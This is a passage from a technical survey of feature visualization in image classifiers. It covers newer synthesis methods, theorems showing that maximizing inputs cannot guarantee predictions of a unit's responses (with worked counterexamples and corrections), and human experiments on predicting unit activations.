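Such images would probably do well on the processing-similarity check, but a high score would mean less than usual because VITAL optimizes something very close to what the check measures. Unlike the check, VITAL ignores where in the image an activation occurs. For example, a channel might have the values 0, 1, 5 and 2 at four positions for a photograph, and 5, 0, 2 and 1 at the same positions for the visualization. VITAL would treat this as a perfect match, but the rank correlation is −0.2.

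A fairer test would use layers that the method had not matched. Görgün and colleagues found that matching only the first and last blocks of a ResNet-50 was enough to produce high-quality images, so someone could make images this way and run the check on the blocks in between. Their evaluation uses other measures, and their reference list does not include *Don't trust your eyes*.

One of those measures, how often a network assigns its own visualizations to the intended class, gives the best available evidence about newer networks.

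| Network | Fourier method | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.30% | 29.43% | 99.90% |
| DenseNet-121 | 15.53% | 9.20% | 99.93% |
| ConvNeXt-base | 60.07% | 66.07% | 99.97% |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.30% | 44.33% | 99.80% |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.03% | 24.87% | 89.60% |

Four of the five networks misclassified most images from the older methods. This can happen because gradient ascent raises the score of one class without limiting the others. The ResNet-50 classified MACO's image of a Maltese dog as a silky terrier, with coral reef as the second-highest score. In the layer just before the output, the Fourier visualizations of five dog breeds landed at nearly the same point, away from any real photographs. So the agreement that Geirhos and colleagues found near the output of Inception-V1 may not hold for newer networks. However, Görgün and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and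 the results depend on the settings. At a higher resolution, MACO's figure for the ResNet-50 fell to 2.10%.

An image can also resemble photographs inside the network without being recognizable. DeepInversion, an older method that also uses activation statistics, came closer to real photographs than VITAL on FID, which measures how much two sets of images differ in a late layer. For the ResNet-50, DeepInversion scored 35.76 and VITAL scored 58.79, where lower is closer. But CLIP identified the class of only 29.90% of DeepInversion's images, compared with 66.62% of VITAL's and 69.11% of real photographs.

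VITAL can also reproduce the cow-on-grass problem, since it matches whatever the reference photographs have in common. To reduce this, Görgün and colleagues optionally weight each activation by how much it contributes to the unit. For the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the unweighted image showed the whole mushroom and the weighted one mainly its cap. They describe this as a trade-off between an image that is easy to understand and one that is faithful to what the network uses. The processing-similarity check would probably favor the whole mushroom.

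### Letting an image generator draw the picture

Some recent methods use a diffusion model, an image generator like Stable Diffusion. *DEXTER* (2025) keeps the generator and classifier fixed and learns a text prompt that makes the generator produce an image that strongly activates the chosen units.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a text prompt is too narrow a channel, because it can't convey everything a unit responds to. They use the unit's activation to steer the diffusion model directly. They also give up the search for a single best image. Instead, they draw samples from the distribution

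q(x) = p(x) · e^(βs(x)) / Z,

where p(x) is the probability of an image among natural images, s(x) is the activation, β sets how much the activation counts and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With β = 0, the samples are natural images. For example, if 99% of natural images gave an activation of 1 and the remaining 1% gave 5, the strongly activating images would make up 36% of the samples with β = 1 and 97% with β = 2. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a given average activation, no other distribution is closer to that of natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They tested the method on features of DINOv3, a recent vision model.

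Images drawn from such a distribution should do well on the processing-similarity check as long as β is moderate, because they are close to photographs. But the natural distribution p has to come from the diffusion model, so, as with other generative networks, the images may contain things the unit doesn't detect. If the model has learned that cows stand on grass, a unit that detects only grass could still yield pictures of cows.

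## What can be predicted about a unit from the inputs that maximize it?

Newer visualization methods produce images that look more like photographs, but most still show only a few inputs that strongly excite a unit. Geirhos and colleagues studied how well anyone could predict the unit's other responses from such inputs, even if the optimization worked perfectly. They proved that for most kinds of function, nobody can guarantee a better prediction than a guess that ignores the images. How much this result applies to real networks depends on what "guarantee" means.

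### The setting

An image is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and a unit is a function f that gives each image a response between 0 and 1. Rescaling puts any unit with bounded responses into this form. The visualization of f consists of four items:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max).

Here x_min is the image with the weakest response, x_max is the image with the strongest, and f_min and f_max are the two responses.

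This is more than an auditor usually has. Many published visualizations show the maximizing image without the unit's response. The theory also assumes access to the true extremes, but gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum, an image that activates the unit more than similar images do but not necessarily more than all others. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that a local maximum is the most one can expect, because the optimization problem is generally non-convex.

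A decoder D is any rule, however sophisticated, that takes the four items and predicts f's response to every image without running the network. It may be a formula, another network or a person. An auditor who has the network can compute f(x) directly, but prediction is used here as a proxy for understanding, since someone who knows what a unit detects should be able to tell roughly how it will respond to a new image. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that this proxy won't capture everyone's idea of understanding.

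Predicting a unit's activation f(x) on an input x can mean any of three tasks. From hardest to easiest, they are predicting f(x) exactly, predicting it within a small error ε, and predicting only whether it is closer to the unit's maximum activation, f_max, or its minimum, f_min.

### Guessing the midpoint

One simple decoder works for every function. It predicts (f_min + f_max)/2 for all images. Every response lies between f_min and f_max, so the error is never more than

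(f_max − f_min)/2.

This is Proposition 1. For example, if a unit's responses range from 0.2 to 0.8, a guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.3. This guess doesn't use the images x_min and x_max, so they help predict the unit's response only if using them guarantees a smaller maximum error.

Theorem 1 rules out reliable prediction of a unit's output from its feature visualization for five classes of function: all functions, neural networks, networks that minimize an expected loss, piecewise affine functions (made of straight pieces) and monotone functions. For every decoder D and every function f in one of these classes, the same class contains a function f′ with the same visualization, Φ(f′) = Φ(f), for which D's error at some input is at least (f_max − f_min)/2.

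The proof needs only an image with a single pixel. Suppose x_min = 0.2, x_max = 0.8, f_min = 0 and f_max = 1. Two functions that fit this visualization are:

| x | 0 to 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| f₂(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Between these values both functions follow straight lines, so f₁ rises between 0.5 and 0.8 and f₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. The decoder receives the same four numbers for both functions, so it has to make the same prediction for both. At x = 0.5, the right answer is 0 for f₁ and 1 for f₂, so any prediction is off by at least 0.5 on one of them.

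A network needs only two ReLUs to compute either function:

f₁(x) = [max(0, x − 0.5) − max(0, x − 0.8)] / 0.3

f₂(x) = [max(0, x − 0.2) − max(0, x − 0.5)] / 0.3.

Both functions are also piecewise affine and never decrease, so the same pair is a counterexample for several classes of functions. For an image with many pixels, the two functions can be defined along the straight line from x_min to x_max. They then differ most at the image halfway between the two visualizations.

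Theorem 2 covers the easiest task, which is to decide whether a unit's output is closer to its maximum or its minimum. At x = 0.5, f₁ is at its minimum and f₂ is at its maximum, so a decoder is wrong about one of them.

### What "No" means

Geirhos and colleagues list what a visualization allows a decoder to predict, given what the auditor already knows about the function.

| Known about f | Value, exactly or within ε | Closer to maximum or minimum | Theorems |
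|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (black box) | No | No | 1, 2 |
| Neural network | No | No | 1, 2 |
| Network that minimizes an expected loss | No | No | 1, 2 |
| Changes no faster than a known rate L | No | Only for small L | 4, 5 |
| Piecewise affine | No | No | 1, 2 |
| Monotone | No | No | 1, 2 |
| Convex | No | No | 3, 2 |
| Affine, several inputs | No | No | 6, 7 |
| Affine, one input | Yes | Yes | 8 |
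| Constant | Yes | Yes | 8 |

"No" means that for nearly every f in the class, the decoder fails on some f′ in the same class that has the same visualization. The exceptions are corner cases such as constant functions, and there are more of them among affine functions. The decoder can still be right about f itself. For example, a decoder that outputs f₂ whenever it receives (0.2, 0.8, 0, 1) is exactly right about f₂ and off by 1 about f₁.

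No one can prove that every decoder fails on every function, because for any function, some decoder could happen to predict it correctly. It is also impossible to prove that a decoder must fail at every input. A continuous function takes every value between its minimum and maximum, so predicting the midpoint of that range is correct for at least one input.

"Yes" means that one decoder exactly predicts every function in the class at every input. A decoder that was correct for 95% of units, or on 95% of photographs, would still get a "No".

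The row for networks that minimize an expected loss is also less informative than it appears. A network belongs to this class if it is the best possible predictor for some distribution of images and labels, and almost any network meets that condition. For a given f, if images x are drawn uniformly at random and each is labeled 1 with probability f(x) and 0 otherwise, the best prediction of the average label is f(x) itself. The row therefore covers training data invented to suit the function, and it doesn't show what networks trained on photographs are like.

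### When the function can't change quickly

An auditor may know that a function is L-Lipschitz, which means that its response changes by at most L times the largest change in any pixel. The two example functions have slopes of 1/0.3, or about 3.33. If L is at least that large, both are possible and the argument works as before. By Theorem 4, the midpoint guess remains unbeatable whenever

2(f_max − f_min) ≤ L|x_max − x_min|,

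that is, whenever the function could climb its whole range in half the distance between the two images.

Suppose L is only 2. To get from 0 at x = 0.2 to 1 at x = 0.8, the function needs an average slope of 1.67, so it has to climb almost steadily. At x = 0.5 it is at most 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so a prediction of 0.5 is off by at most 0.1. The auditor's predictions can be further off outside this interval. At x = 0 the response can be anything from 0 to 0.4, so the best guess, 0.2, may be off by 0.2, which is the largest error the best guess can have at any input.

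Geirhos and colleagues' published bound for this case is too high. Their formula gives a minimum error of 0.4, but the predictions just described are never off by more than 0.2. The proof leaves out a step. It constructs two functions that differ by 0.4, but a decoder that predicts halfway between them is off by only 0.2. The formula can also give impossible values. For x_min = 0.7, x_max = 0.8, a range of 0.15 and L = 2, it gives a minimum error of 1.4, although all responses lie between 0 and 1. Halving the bound and capping it at half the range fixes both problems.

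The table's "Only for small L" is slightly too optimistic. With L = 2, the response at 0.5 may be 0.4 or 0.6, so a decoder still can't determine which extreme is closer. This ambiguity affects only inputs between 0.45 and 0.55. Limiting the slope therefore makes the visualization much more informative, but not completely reliable.

For real images, the limit has to be very strict. Suppose a unit's responses range from 0 to 1 and its two visualizations differ by at most 0.9 in any pixel. The condition in Theorem 4 then holds once L reaches about 2.2. It fails only if changing every pixel by 4/255 never changes the unit's response by more than 0.035. Adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to such changes, but the adversarially trained ResNet-50 could still be manipulated.

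### Convex functions

A convex function is bowl-shaped, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Requiring convexity rules out f₁ and f₂, which bend downward as they level off at the top. Geirhos and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result, Theorem 3, in which the unavoidable error is a quarter of the range instead of half.

If x_min = 0, x_max = 1 and the function's values range from 0 to 1, the visualization fits both f(x) = x and a function that stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises steadily to 1. These functions differ by 0.5 at x = 0.5, so a decoder given only the visualization is off by at least 0.25 there for one of them.

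The paper leaves open whether a decoder could use convexity to reduce its error to a quarter. It couldn't, because a different pair of functions gives a higher bound. If the second function stays at 0 until 0.9 and then rises steeply, the two functions differ by 0.9 at that point, and the decoder's error is at least 0.45. If it stays at 0 until 0.99, the error is at least 0.495. No decoder can guarantee an error below half the range, so convexity doesn't improve the worst case.

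Knowing that the function is convex does help on average. Every convex function with this visualization lies between 0 and x, so a decoder that predicts x/2 is off by at most 0.25 on average over all inputs, while the midpoint guess can be off by almost 0.5.

### Affine functions

Geirhos and colleagues prove a positive result, Theorem 8, for only two classes in the table, affine functions and constant functions. An affine function is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. With one pixel, its graph is a straight line, and the visualization gives two points on that line, which determine the whole function. A constant function has the same value everywhere, so its minimum is enough to determine it.

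A second pixel is enough to break this. Suppose x_min = (0, 1), x_max = (1, 0) and the range is 0 to 1. Both of these functions fit:

f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = 1 − x₂.

For the image (1, 1), f is 1 and g is 0, so by Theorems 6 and 7 a decoder cannot guarantee an error below half the range or a correct choice between the two extremes.

The proof of Theorem 6 wrongly counts another case as solved. If x_min = (0, 0) and x_max = (1, 1), the functions x₁ and x₂ both fit, but for the image (1, 0) x₁ gives 1 and x₂ gives 0. The theorem is still true because it doesn't cover this case, but affine functions are harder to recover than the proof suggests.

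For every affine function of two or more pixels whose weights are all nonzero, the maximizing image is 1 wherever the weight is positive and 0 wherever it is negative, and the minimizing image is the reverse. We can therefore work out the sign of each weight from these images, and the sum of the weights' absolute values from the range of the function's output, but not how that sum is divided among the pixels. A unit that depends almost entirely on one pixel can have the same visualization as one that gives equal weight to all 150,528 numbers in a color image.

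As with the hard-coded *Mona Lisa*, the result depends on how the search limits the image. If it bounds the overall magnitude instead of each pixel, the maximizing image is proportional to the weights, and the auditor can recover the whole function from that image and the maximum and minimum responses. Suppose the function is 0.3x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.5 and the image must have length 1, with negative pixel values allowed. The maximizing image is (0.6, 0.8), with a response of 1, and the minimum response is 0. Multiplying the maximizing image by half the range gives the weights, 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.3, 0.4), and the midpoint of the range gives the constant, 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues also note that regularization could make affine functions predictable. This result doesn't apply to units deep inside a network, because they are not affine functions of the pixels.

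### Repairing the ties

The proof of Theorem 1 has a gap. It works only if the visualization returns 0.2 and 0.8 for both f₁ and f₂, but f₁ reaches its minimum at every point from 0 to 0.5, and f₂ reaches its maximum at every point from 0.5 to 1. A method that always returned the leftmost maximum would give 0.8 for f₁ but 0.5 for f₂, so the decoder could tell them apart.

Tilting the flat parts slightly removes the ties:

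| x | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted f₁ | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Tilted f₂ | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |

Both functions now have a single minimum at 0.2 and a single maximum at 0.8. They differ by 0.98 at x = 0.5, so a decoder is off by at least 0.49 on one of them. A smaller tilt brings this error bound as close as one likes to 0.5, half the range, without reaching it. No decoder can therefore guarantee a maximum error below 0.5. This repair works for black boxes, neural networks and piecewise affine functions, and similar tilts work for the convex and affine examples.

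Adding a tilt doesn't always work for monotone functions, because the tilted functions fall again after 0.8. If an increasing function has a single maximum and a single minimum, they must be at 1 and 0. A tilt works in that case, because one function can rise slowly and then quickly while the other rises quickly and then slowly. But if the visualization of an increasing function gives 0.8 as the maximizing input, the function must be flat from 0.8 to 1. This makes a tie unavoidable, and the result depends on how the method chooses among equal inputs.

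For real images, visualizations are least informative in the case that can be repaired. If a unit has a unique maximum and a unique minimum, and responds more strongly whenever any pixel gets brighter, its visualizations are always a white image and a black one, regardless of its other properties.

### Average error instead of worst error

Theorem 1 uses a decoder's worst error, so a single bad input is enough for the decoder to fail. An auditor might not mind a decoder that failed on only one input. Geirhos and colleagues write that they chose this measure for simplicity and that their results could be extended to others.

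For functions of a continuous input, a large worst error doesn't imply even a fairly large average error. A spike with height 1 and width 0.001 has a maximum of 1 but an average of at most 0.001. The implication would hold in a finite-dimensional space, where any two norms (ways of measuring the size of a difference) agree up to a constant factor, but these functions form an infinite-dimensional space. The average error therefore has to be calculated separately.

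The gap between f₁ and f₂ grows from 0 at x = 0.2 to 1 at x = 0.5 and shrinks back to 0 at x = 0.8. The average gap over all inputs is the area of this triangle, ½ × 0.6 × 1 = 0.3. A decoder must therefore have an average error of at least 0.15 on at least one of the two functions. Predicting (f₁ + f₂)/2 gives an average error of exactly 0.15 on both, while the midpoint guess gives 0.425 on both.

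The visualization is useful on average to an auditor who knows that the function is monotone. The response must be 0 for inputs up to 0.2 and 1 for inputs of 0.8 or more. If she predicts 0.5 in between, her average error is at most 0.3 for any monotone function with this visualization. Theorem 1 doesn't show this advantage because it concerns her worst error, which is still 0.5.

Knowing only that the function is a neural network gives no such advantage. Suppose one function is close to 0 everywhere except for a narrow spike at x_max, and another is close to 1 everywhere except for a narrow dip at x_min. They have the same visualization but differ by almost 1 at nearly every input. A decoder makes the same predictions for both, so its average error is at least almost 0.5 on one of them. For this class, the average error can therefore be about as large as the worst error.

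### Photographs instead of all inputs

The theorems apply to every possible image, and nearly all of these are noise. An auditor cares about photographs, so a decoder that failed only on noise, or on a blend of two visualizations, would be good enough.

The spike and the dip show that this isn't possible for networks in general either. If no photograph lies inside the spike or the dip, the two functions give nearly opposite responses to every photograph. The manipulated networks in the earlier sections are practical examples of this. For classes with more structure, such as functions with a small L, restricting the inputs to photographs could make predictions easier, but the theorems don't address this.

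An auditor could also replace the optimized images with the photographs that activate the unit most. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their results extend to these photographs, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ greatly, even close to those points.

A list of top photographs adds only a little information. Suppose the tenth and last photograph on the list has a response of 0.9 and the lowest response in the dataset is 0. Every photograph not on the list then has a response between 0 and 0.9. Without further knowledge, the best guess for each of them is 0.45, which may be off by as much as 0.45.

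Adding more inputs would eventually help if the auditor also knew L. In one dimension with L = 2, recording the response at intervals of 0.1 limits the error between recorded points to 0.1. But a grid with ten values per pixel needs 100 points for two pixels, 1,000 for three, and ten times as many for each additional pixel.

### Does training produce the bad cases?

The theorems prove that a misleading f′ exists, but the most serious objection is that it might never occur in a trained network. Suppose 95% of trained units with a certain visualization behaved like f₂ and 5% like f₁. A decoder that always answered "f₂" would be exactly right about 95% of these units, and Theorem 1 would still be true.

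Geirhos and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, not convoluted ones that training would never find, and that each can be extended to a large family. They also concede that the training data may make such functions more or less likely. They leave the question open because settling it would require a detailed understanding of which networks training on realistic data tends to produce.

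Their reply shows that training could produce such functions, but not that it does. A function that depends only on an image's position between two visualizations is easy to write down but would be little use for classifying photographs. The units of a trained network must work together to classify photographs, and the theorems don't include this constraint. Still, visualizations can mislead even when no one has manipulated the network. For example, a decoder that relied on the first visualization of GoogLeNet's fur unit would have failed on the furry-looking spoon.

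Geirhos and colleagues also address experiments in which people predict responses from visualizations better than chance, which seems to contradict Theorem 2. They answer that a decoder may happen to suit a particular function, but that for every function on which an observer did significantly better than chance, there is another in the same class on which the observer would do significantly worse than chance. Nobody can currently tell in advance which kind of function they have.

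That last claim is true only for some classes. Suppose a decoder answers "closer to the maximum" whenever x is above 0.5. The correct boundary is 0.65 for f₁ and 0.35 for f₂, so the decoder is right on about 85% of inputs for both functions, and doing well on one doesn't make it do badly on the other. The claim does hold for the spike and the dip, where a decoder that is right on about 85% of inputs for one is wrong on roughly 85% for the other. Even then, the decoder's accuracy suffers only if training produces both functions.

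They also accept that their list of assumptions isn't exhaustive, and that other knowledge about a function might allow better predictions. They suggest looking for structures that make units predictable and building networks with those structures.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) responds differently to the criticism of feature visualization. It argues that people have difficulty with the images because they are unrealistic and used in isolation, and recommends combining them with other methods, such as concept-based explanations. According to the theory, only adding other methods is sure to help, because they can supply evidence about other inputs, while a more realistic maximizing image is still a single input.

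### What training pins down

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence determines it uniquely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends instead considering the whole set of internal structures consistent with the evidence. By Theorem 1, the set of functions with a given visualization contains two very different functions. The open problem is how trained networks are distributed within that set.

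Recent results suggest that training narrows the possibilities considerably. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) proves that for several kinds of model, including supervised classifiers, training nearly determines the intermediate layers up to a rigid transformation, such as a rotation. How closely it determines a layer depends on the part of the network between that layer and the output.

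A rotation preserves the layer as a whole but changes its individual units, which are what feature visualization usually targets. For example, if two units respond to a photograph with 3 and 4, they might respond with 5 and 0 after a rotation. The overall strength is still √(3² + 4²) = 5. In experiments with existing networks, independent component analysis, which searches for statistically independent directions, could largely resolve the ambiguity between rotations.

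*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studies when supervised training recovers the hidden variables behind the data, which for photographs might be an object's size or color. Zhou and Klindt prove that if a network's representation has at least as many dimensions as there are hidden variables, the best encoders are linear in those variables. If it has fewer, recovery generally fails and the encoders become nonlinear. With additional constraints, training can recover the individual variables, not just mixtures of them.

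If real networks worked like this, a unit could be a complicated function of the pixels but a simple function of something meaningful, which is the kind of benign function the objection refers to. Even then, the visualization wouldn't be enough to predict the behavior of a unit that mixes several variables. Suppose one unit computes 0.9 × furriness + 0.1 × size and another computes 0.1 × furriness + 0.9 × size. Both respond most strongly to something large and very furry, so their visualizations would match, as in Theorem 6. A unit that tracked a single variable wouldn't have this problem.

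*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on inputs unlike their training data, so they may still differ on optimized images.

The ambiguity extends from single units to circuits. In the experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), several circuits could reproduce the same network's behavior, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

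None of these works proves how accurately a decoder could predict a typical trained unit from its visualization, and the problem Geirhos and colleagues posed still appears to be open.

### Random inputs instead of extreme ones

The auditor can get guarantees about average behavior by looking at responses to randomly drawn inputs instead of the two extremes. The functions f₁ and f₂ differ at every input between 0.2 and 0.8, so each input drawn uniformly at random has a 60% chance of distinguishing them. The chance that ten such inputs all fail to do so is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000.

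Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn this idea into guarantees for methods that match a unit to a concept such as "cat". These methods measure how well each concept in a fixed list agrees with the unit on a sample of images, then choose the best match. Yan and colleagues note that this resembles machine learning in reverse, because the methods search for a concept that fits part of a network, whereas training searches for a network that fits a human concept. Standard results about learning from random samples therefore apply.

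One measure of agreement is accuracy, the share of images on which the unit is active exactly when the concept is present. For a list of K concepts and a random sample of n images, the measured accuracy of every concept is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

r = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) )

of its true value. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.023. The chosen concept's true accuracy is then at most 2r, or 4.6 percentage points, below that of the best concept on the list.

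This guarantee holds regardless of the unit's slope, shape or training. It covers only typical images from the distribution the sample came from, so the unit could still behave quite differently on rare or optimized images. The method also compares only the concepts on the list, so if none of them describes the unit, it still returns the closest match.

A small r isn't always enough to find the right concept. In one of the researchers' simulated cases, the concept occurs in 0.1% of images, and the unit is active on 5% of all images, including 90% of those that contain the concept. The concept's accuracy is 95.08%. An unrelated concept that is equally rare would have an accuracy of 94.91%, because the unit is usually inactive and the concept is usually absent. The sample can't distinguish the two concepts because their accuracies differ by only 0.17 percentage points, while r is 2.3 points.

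AUROC doesn't give a concept a higher score merely for being rare, but estimating it takes many more images. For a concept with a frequency of 0.1%, the same sample of 10,000 gives an error bound of 0.73, which is too large to be useful for a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take about 2.1 million images. Yan and colleagues also developed a method that repeats the search on resampled data and returns a set of candidate concepts, with a guaranteed probability that the set includes the right one.

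## Can people predict a unit's responses from its visualization?

People can often predict a unit's responses from its visualization, but mainly for photographs that activate the unit very strongly or very weakly. Theorem 2 rules out any guarantee that people will tell strong responses from weak ones, but experiments since 2020 have measured how often they do.

### Choosing between two photographs

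Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the first such tests on units inside a network in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In each trial, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate one unit of Inception-V1 and nine that weakly activate it. They had to choose which of two new photographs activates the unit more. The reference images were either visualizations made with the 2017 Fourier method or photographs from ImageNet.

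Ten people familiar with neural networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 units. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with visualizations and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they answered correctly, they were more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with visualizations.

The second experiment had 23 participants and 80 units. The 13 laypeople did about as well as the experts. Accuracy with photographs was 91%, almost the same as before, but accuracy with visualizations fell to 72%. That drop exceeds the reported margins of error of 4 points on each figure, so the usefulness of visualizations seems to vary a good deal with the units tested.

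Many publications show just one maximizing image per unit. When participants saw only one, their accuracy was 64% with a visualization and 73% with a photograph. Suppose a participant knows the answer in a share p of trials and guesses in the rest. Her accuracy is then

a = p + (1 − p)/2, so p = 2a − 1.

By this estimate, participants could tell the answer from a single visualization in 28% of trials, compared with 64% for the full set of images in the first experiment.

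Hand-picking the units doesn't seem to explain participants' success. They did only slightly better on units chosen for clear visualizations than on randomly selected ones, and the difference was not significant. However, only nine units were hand-picked, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

### Covering part of a photograph

A supposed advantage of visualizations over photographs is that they separate what excites a unit, such as feathers, from what merely appears alongside it, such as beaks or blue sky.

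Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with photographs that strongly activated a unit. They made two copies of each photograph and covered part of each copy with a plain square of 90 × 90 pixels. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. For example, someone who knows that a unit detects feathers should choose the copy in which the feathers are still visible.

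Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions. Their accuracy was 67% with visualizations and 60% with no reference images. Accuracy was also 66% to 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and visualizations, and with photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important area. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers.

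Participants could do fairly well without knowing anything about the unit. Always choosing the copy whose square hid less of the main object would have been right 63% of the time, as would always choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied area.

| Test | No references | Visualizations | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, first experiment | Near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Two photographs, second experiment | Not tested | 72% | 91% |
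| Same, with one maximizing image | Not tested | 64% | 73% |
| Partly covered photograph | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines *explanation utility* as the probability of a correct prediction with an explanation minus the probability without it. The utility of visualizations was about 32 percentage points in the first experiment with two photographs but only 7 in the covering test.

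The covering test therefore gives no evidence that visualizations help people identify causes better than photographs do. But it may have missed a small advantage, since a square of fixed size can't always cover exactly the part of the image that the unit responds to.

### Do the results hold for other networks?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph test on 84 randomly selected units from each of nine networks. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. When the references were photographs, people were about 80% accurate on every network, and no newer network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

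Visualizations helped less than photographs in every network where the researchers tested both. The researchers left out visualizations for the vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make such images. Settings tuned for GoogLeNet might have put the other networks at a disadvantage, so the researchers adjusted the number of steps and the variety of the images for each unit.

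People predicted units' responses from visualizations significantly better for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for any other network tested this way except GoogLeNet. This agrees with the theory, in which a limit on how quickly a unit's response can change makes its visualization more informative. But adversarial training also makes visualizations look clearer, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

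People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had read a visualization correctly, so auditors have little reason to rely on theirs. Confident answers were more often correct for almost all the networks when people saw photographs, but for at most two networks when they saw visualizations.

### How much do extreme photographs help?

Borowski and colleagues designed their test to get the best possible performance, and they warn that less extreme photographs might give different results. They ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs by how strongly each activated the unit, then took the strongly activating test photograph from the top 110 and the weakly activating one from the bottom 20. About one in 570,000 random pairs would contain one photograph from each group.

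A person can pass such a test with the wrong idea of what the unit detects. Someone who thought GoogLeNet's fur unit detected dogs' heads would correctly choose a photograph of a dog over one of a bridge. Only a less obvious example, such as the furry-looking spoon, would expose the mistake.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel made the test harder for two versions of ResNet-50 by taking the test photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy with visualizations as references fell close to chance, even though these photographs still activate the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do. Accuracy with photographs as references also fell sharply.

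The harder test would be unfair if the most extreme photographs activated a unit for a different reason than slightly weaker ones. The distribution of activations would then probably have a separate peak at the top, but the researchers found that it tapered off smoothly. For these two networks, visualizations gave people almost no help in predicting a unit's responses to photographs only slightly less extreme. The researchers did not run the harder test on GoogLeNet, where visualizations had worked better.

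Participants can also use the weakly activating reference images to rule out a photograph. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps by replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which give little information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

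In the earlier study, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but relative to these new baselines, the transformer does better. The baselines apply when the references are photographs, but visualizations of weakly activating images could allow the same shortcut.

### Newer measurements

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that don't allow this shortcut. Participants either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to respond, or described the feature in words. They tested six vision transformers and analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The median score for clicking ranged from 71 to 86, where 50 is chance.

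These scores don't measure how much people learned from visualizations alone, because participants saw a MACO visualization together with nine photographs and heatmaps marking where the feature responded. The features were also directions in a layer's activity rather than single units. They came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to break that activity down into separate concepts.

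The new study again found that participants' confidence could be misleading. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet this network had the lowest scores for clicking and for agreement between people's descriptions.

Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to describe visualizations and judge how well each matched a word or a set of photographs. Their method, VITAL, did much better than the older methods. This shows that people can recognize what is in VITAL's images, but not that they can predict a unit's responses from them.

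Tests with people are expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. According to Colin and colleagues, a later method replaces the participants with a measure of visual similarity, and its scores correlate with human results. For features described in words, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) outlines automated systems that have a language model write a description, then score how well that description predicts the feature's activations.

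### Why success doesn't contradict the theorem

Above-chance accuracy on particular units is compatible with Theorem 2, as Geirhos and colleagues argue, because the theorem only rules out a guarantee that holds for every function in a class.

The choice of test images can hide people's inability to predict some of a unit's responses. The functions f₁ and f₂ from the previous section agree on inputs up to 0.2 and from 0.8 upward, so a person tested only on those inputs could get every answer right for both. At 0.5, the functions give opposite responses, and she would have no way to tell which response belonged to which function.

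The experiments still provide some evidence about what training produces. Suppose that for every unit whose responses people predict correctly, training were equally likely to produce an opposite unit, with the same visualization but the reverse responses to the two test photographs. People would give the same answer for both units and be right about only one, so their average accuracy would be 50%. Their actual accuracy was 82%, so at most about 18% of the tested units could have been such opposites, apart from sampling error.

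These results partly answer a question Geirhos and colleagues left open, whether training tends to produce units that people can interpret. In Inception-V1 it does, at least well enough for people to tell the photographs that activate a unit most from those that activate it least. This is probably because many trained units respond to features that people also notice, such as fur or stripes. But the experiments can't rule out units whose visualizations match their behavior only at the extremes, and the results at the 99th percentile suggest that people's understanding doesn't extend far beyond the extremes.

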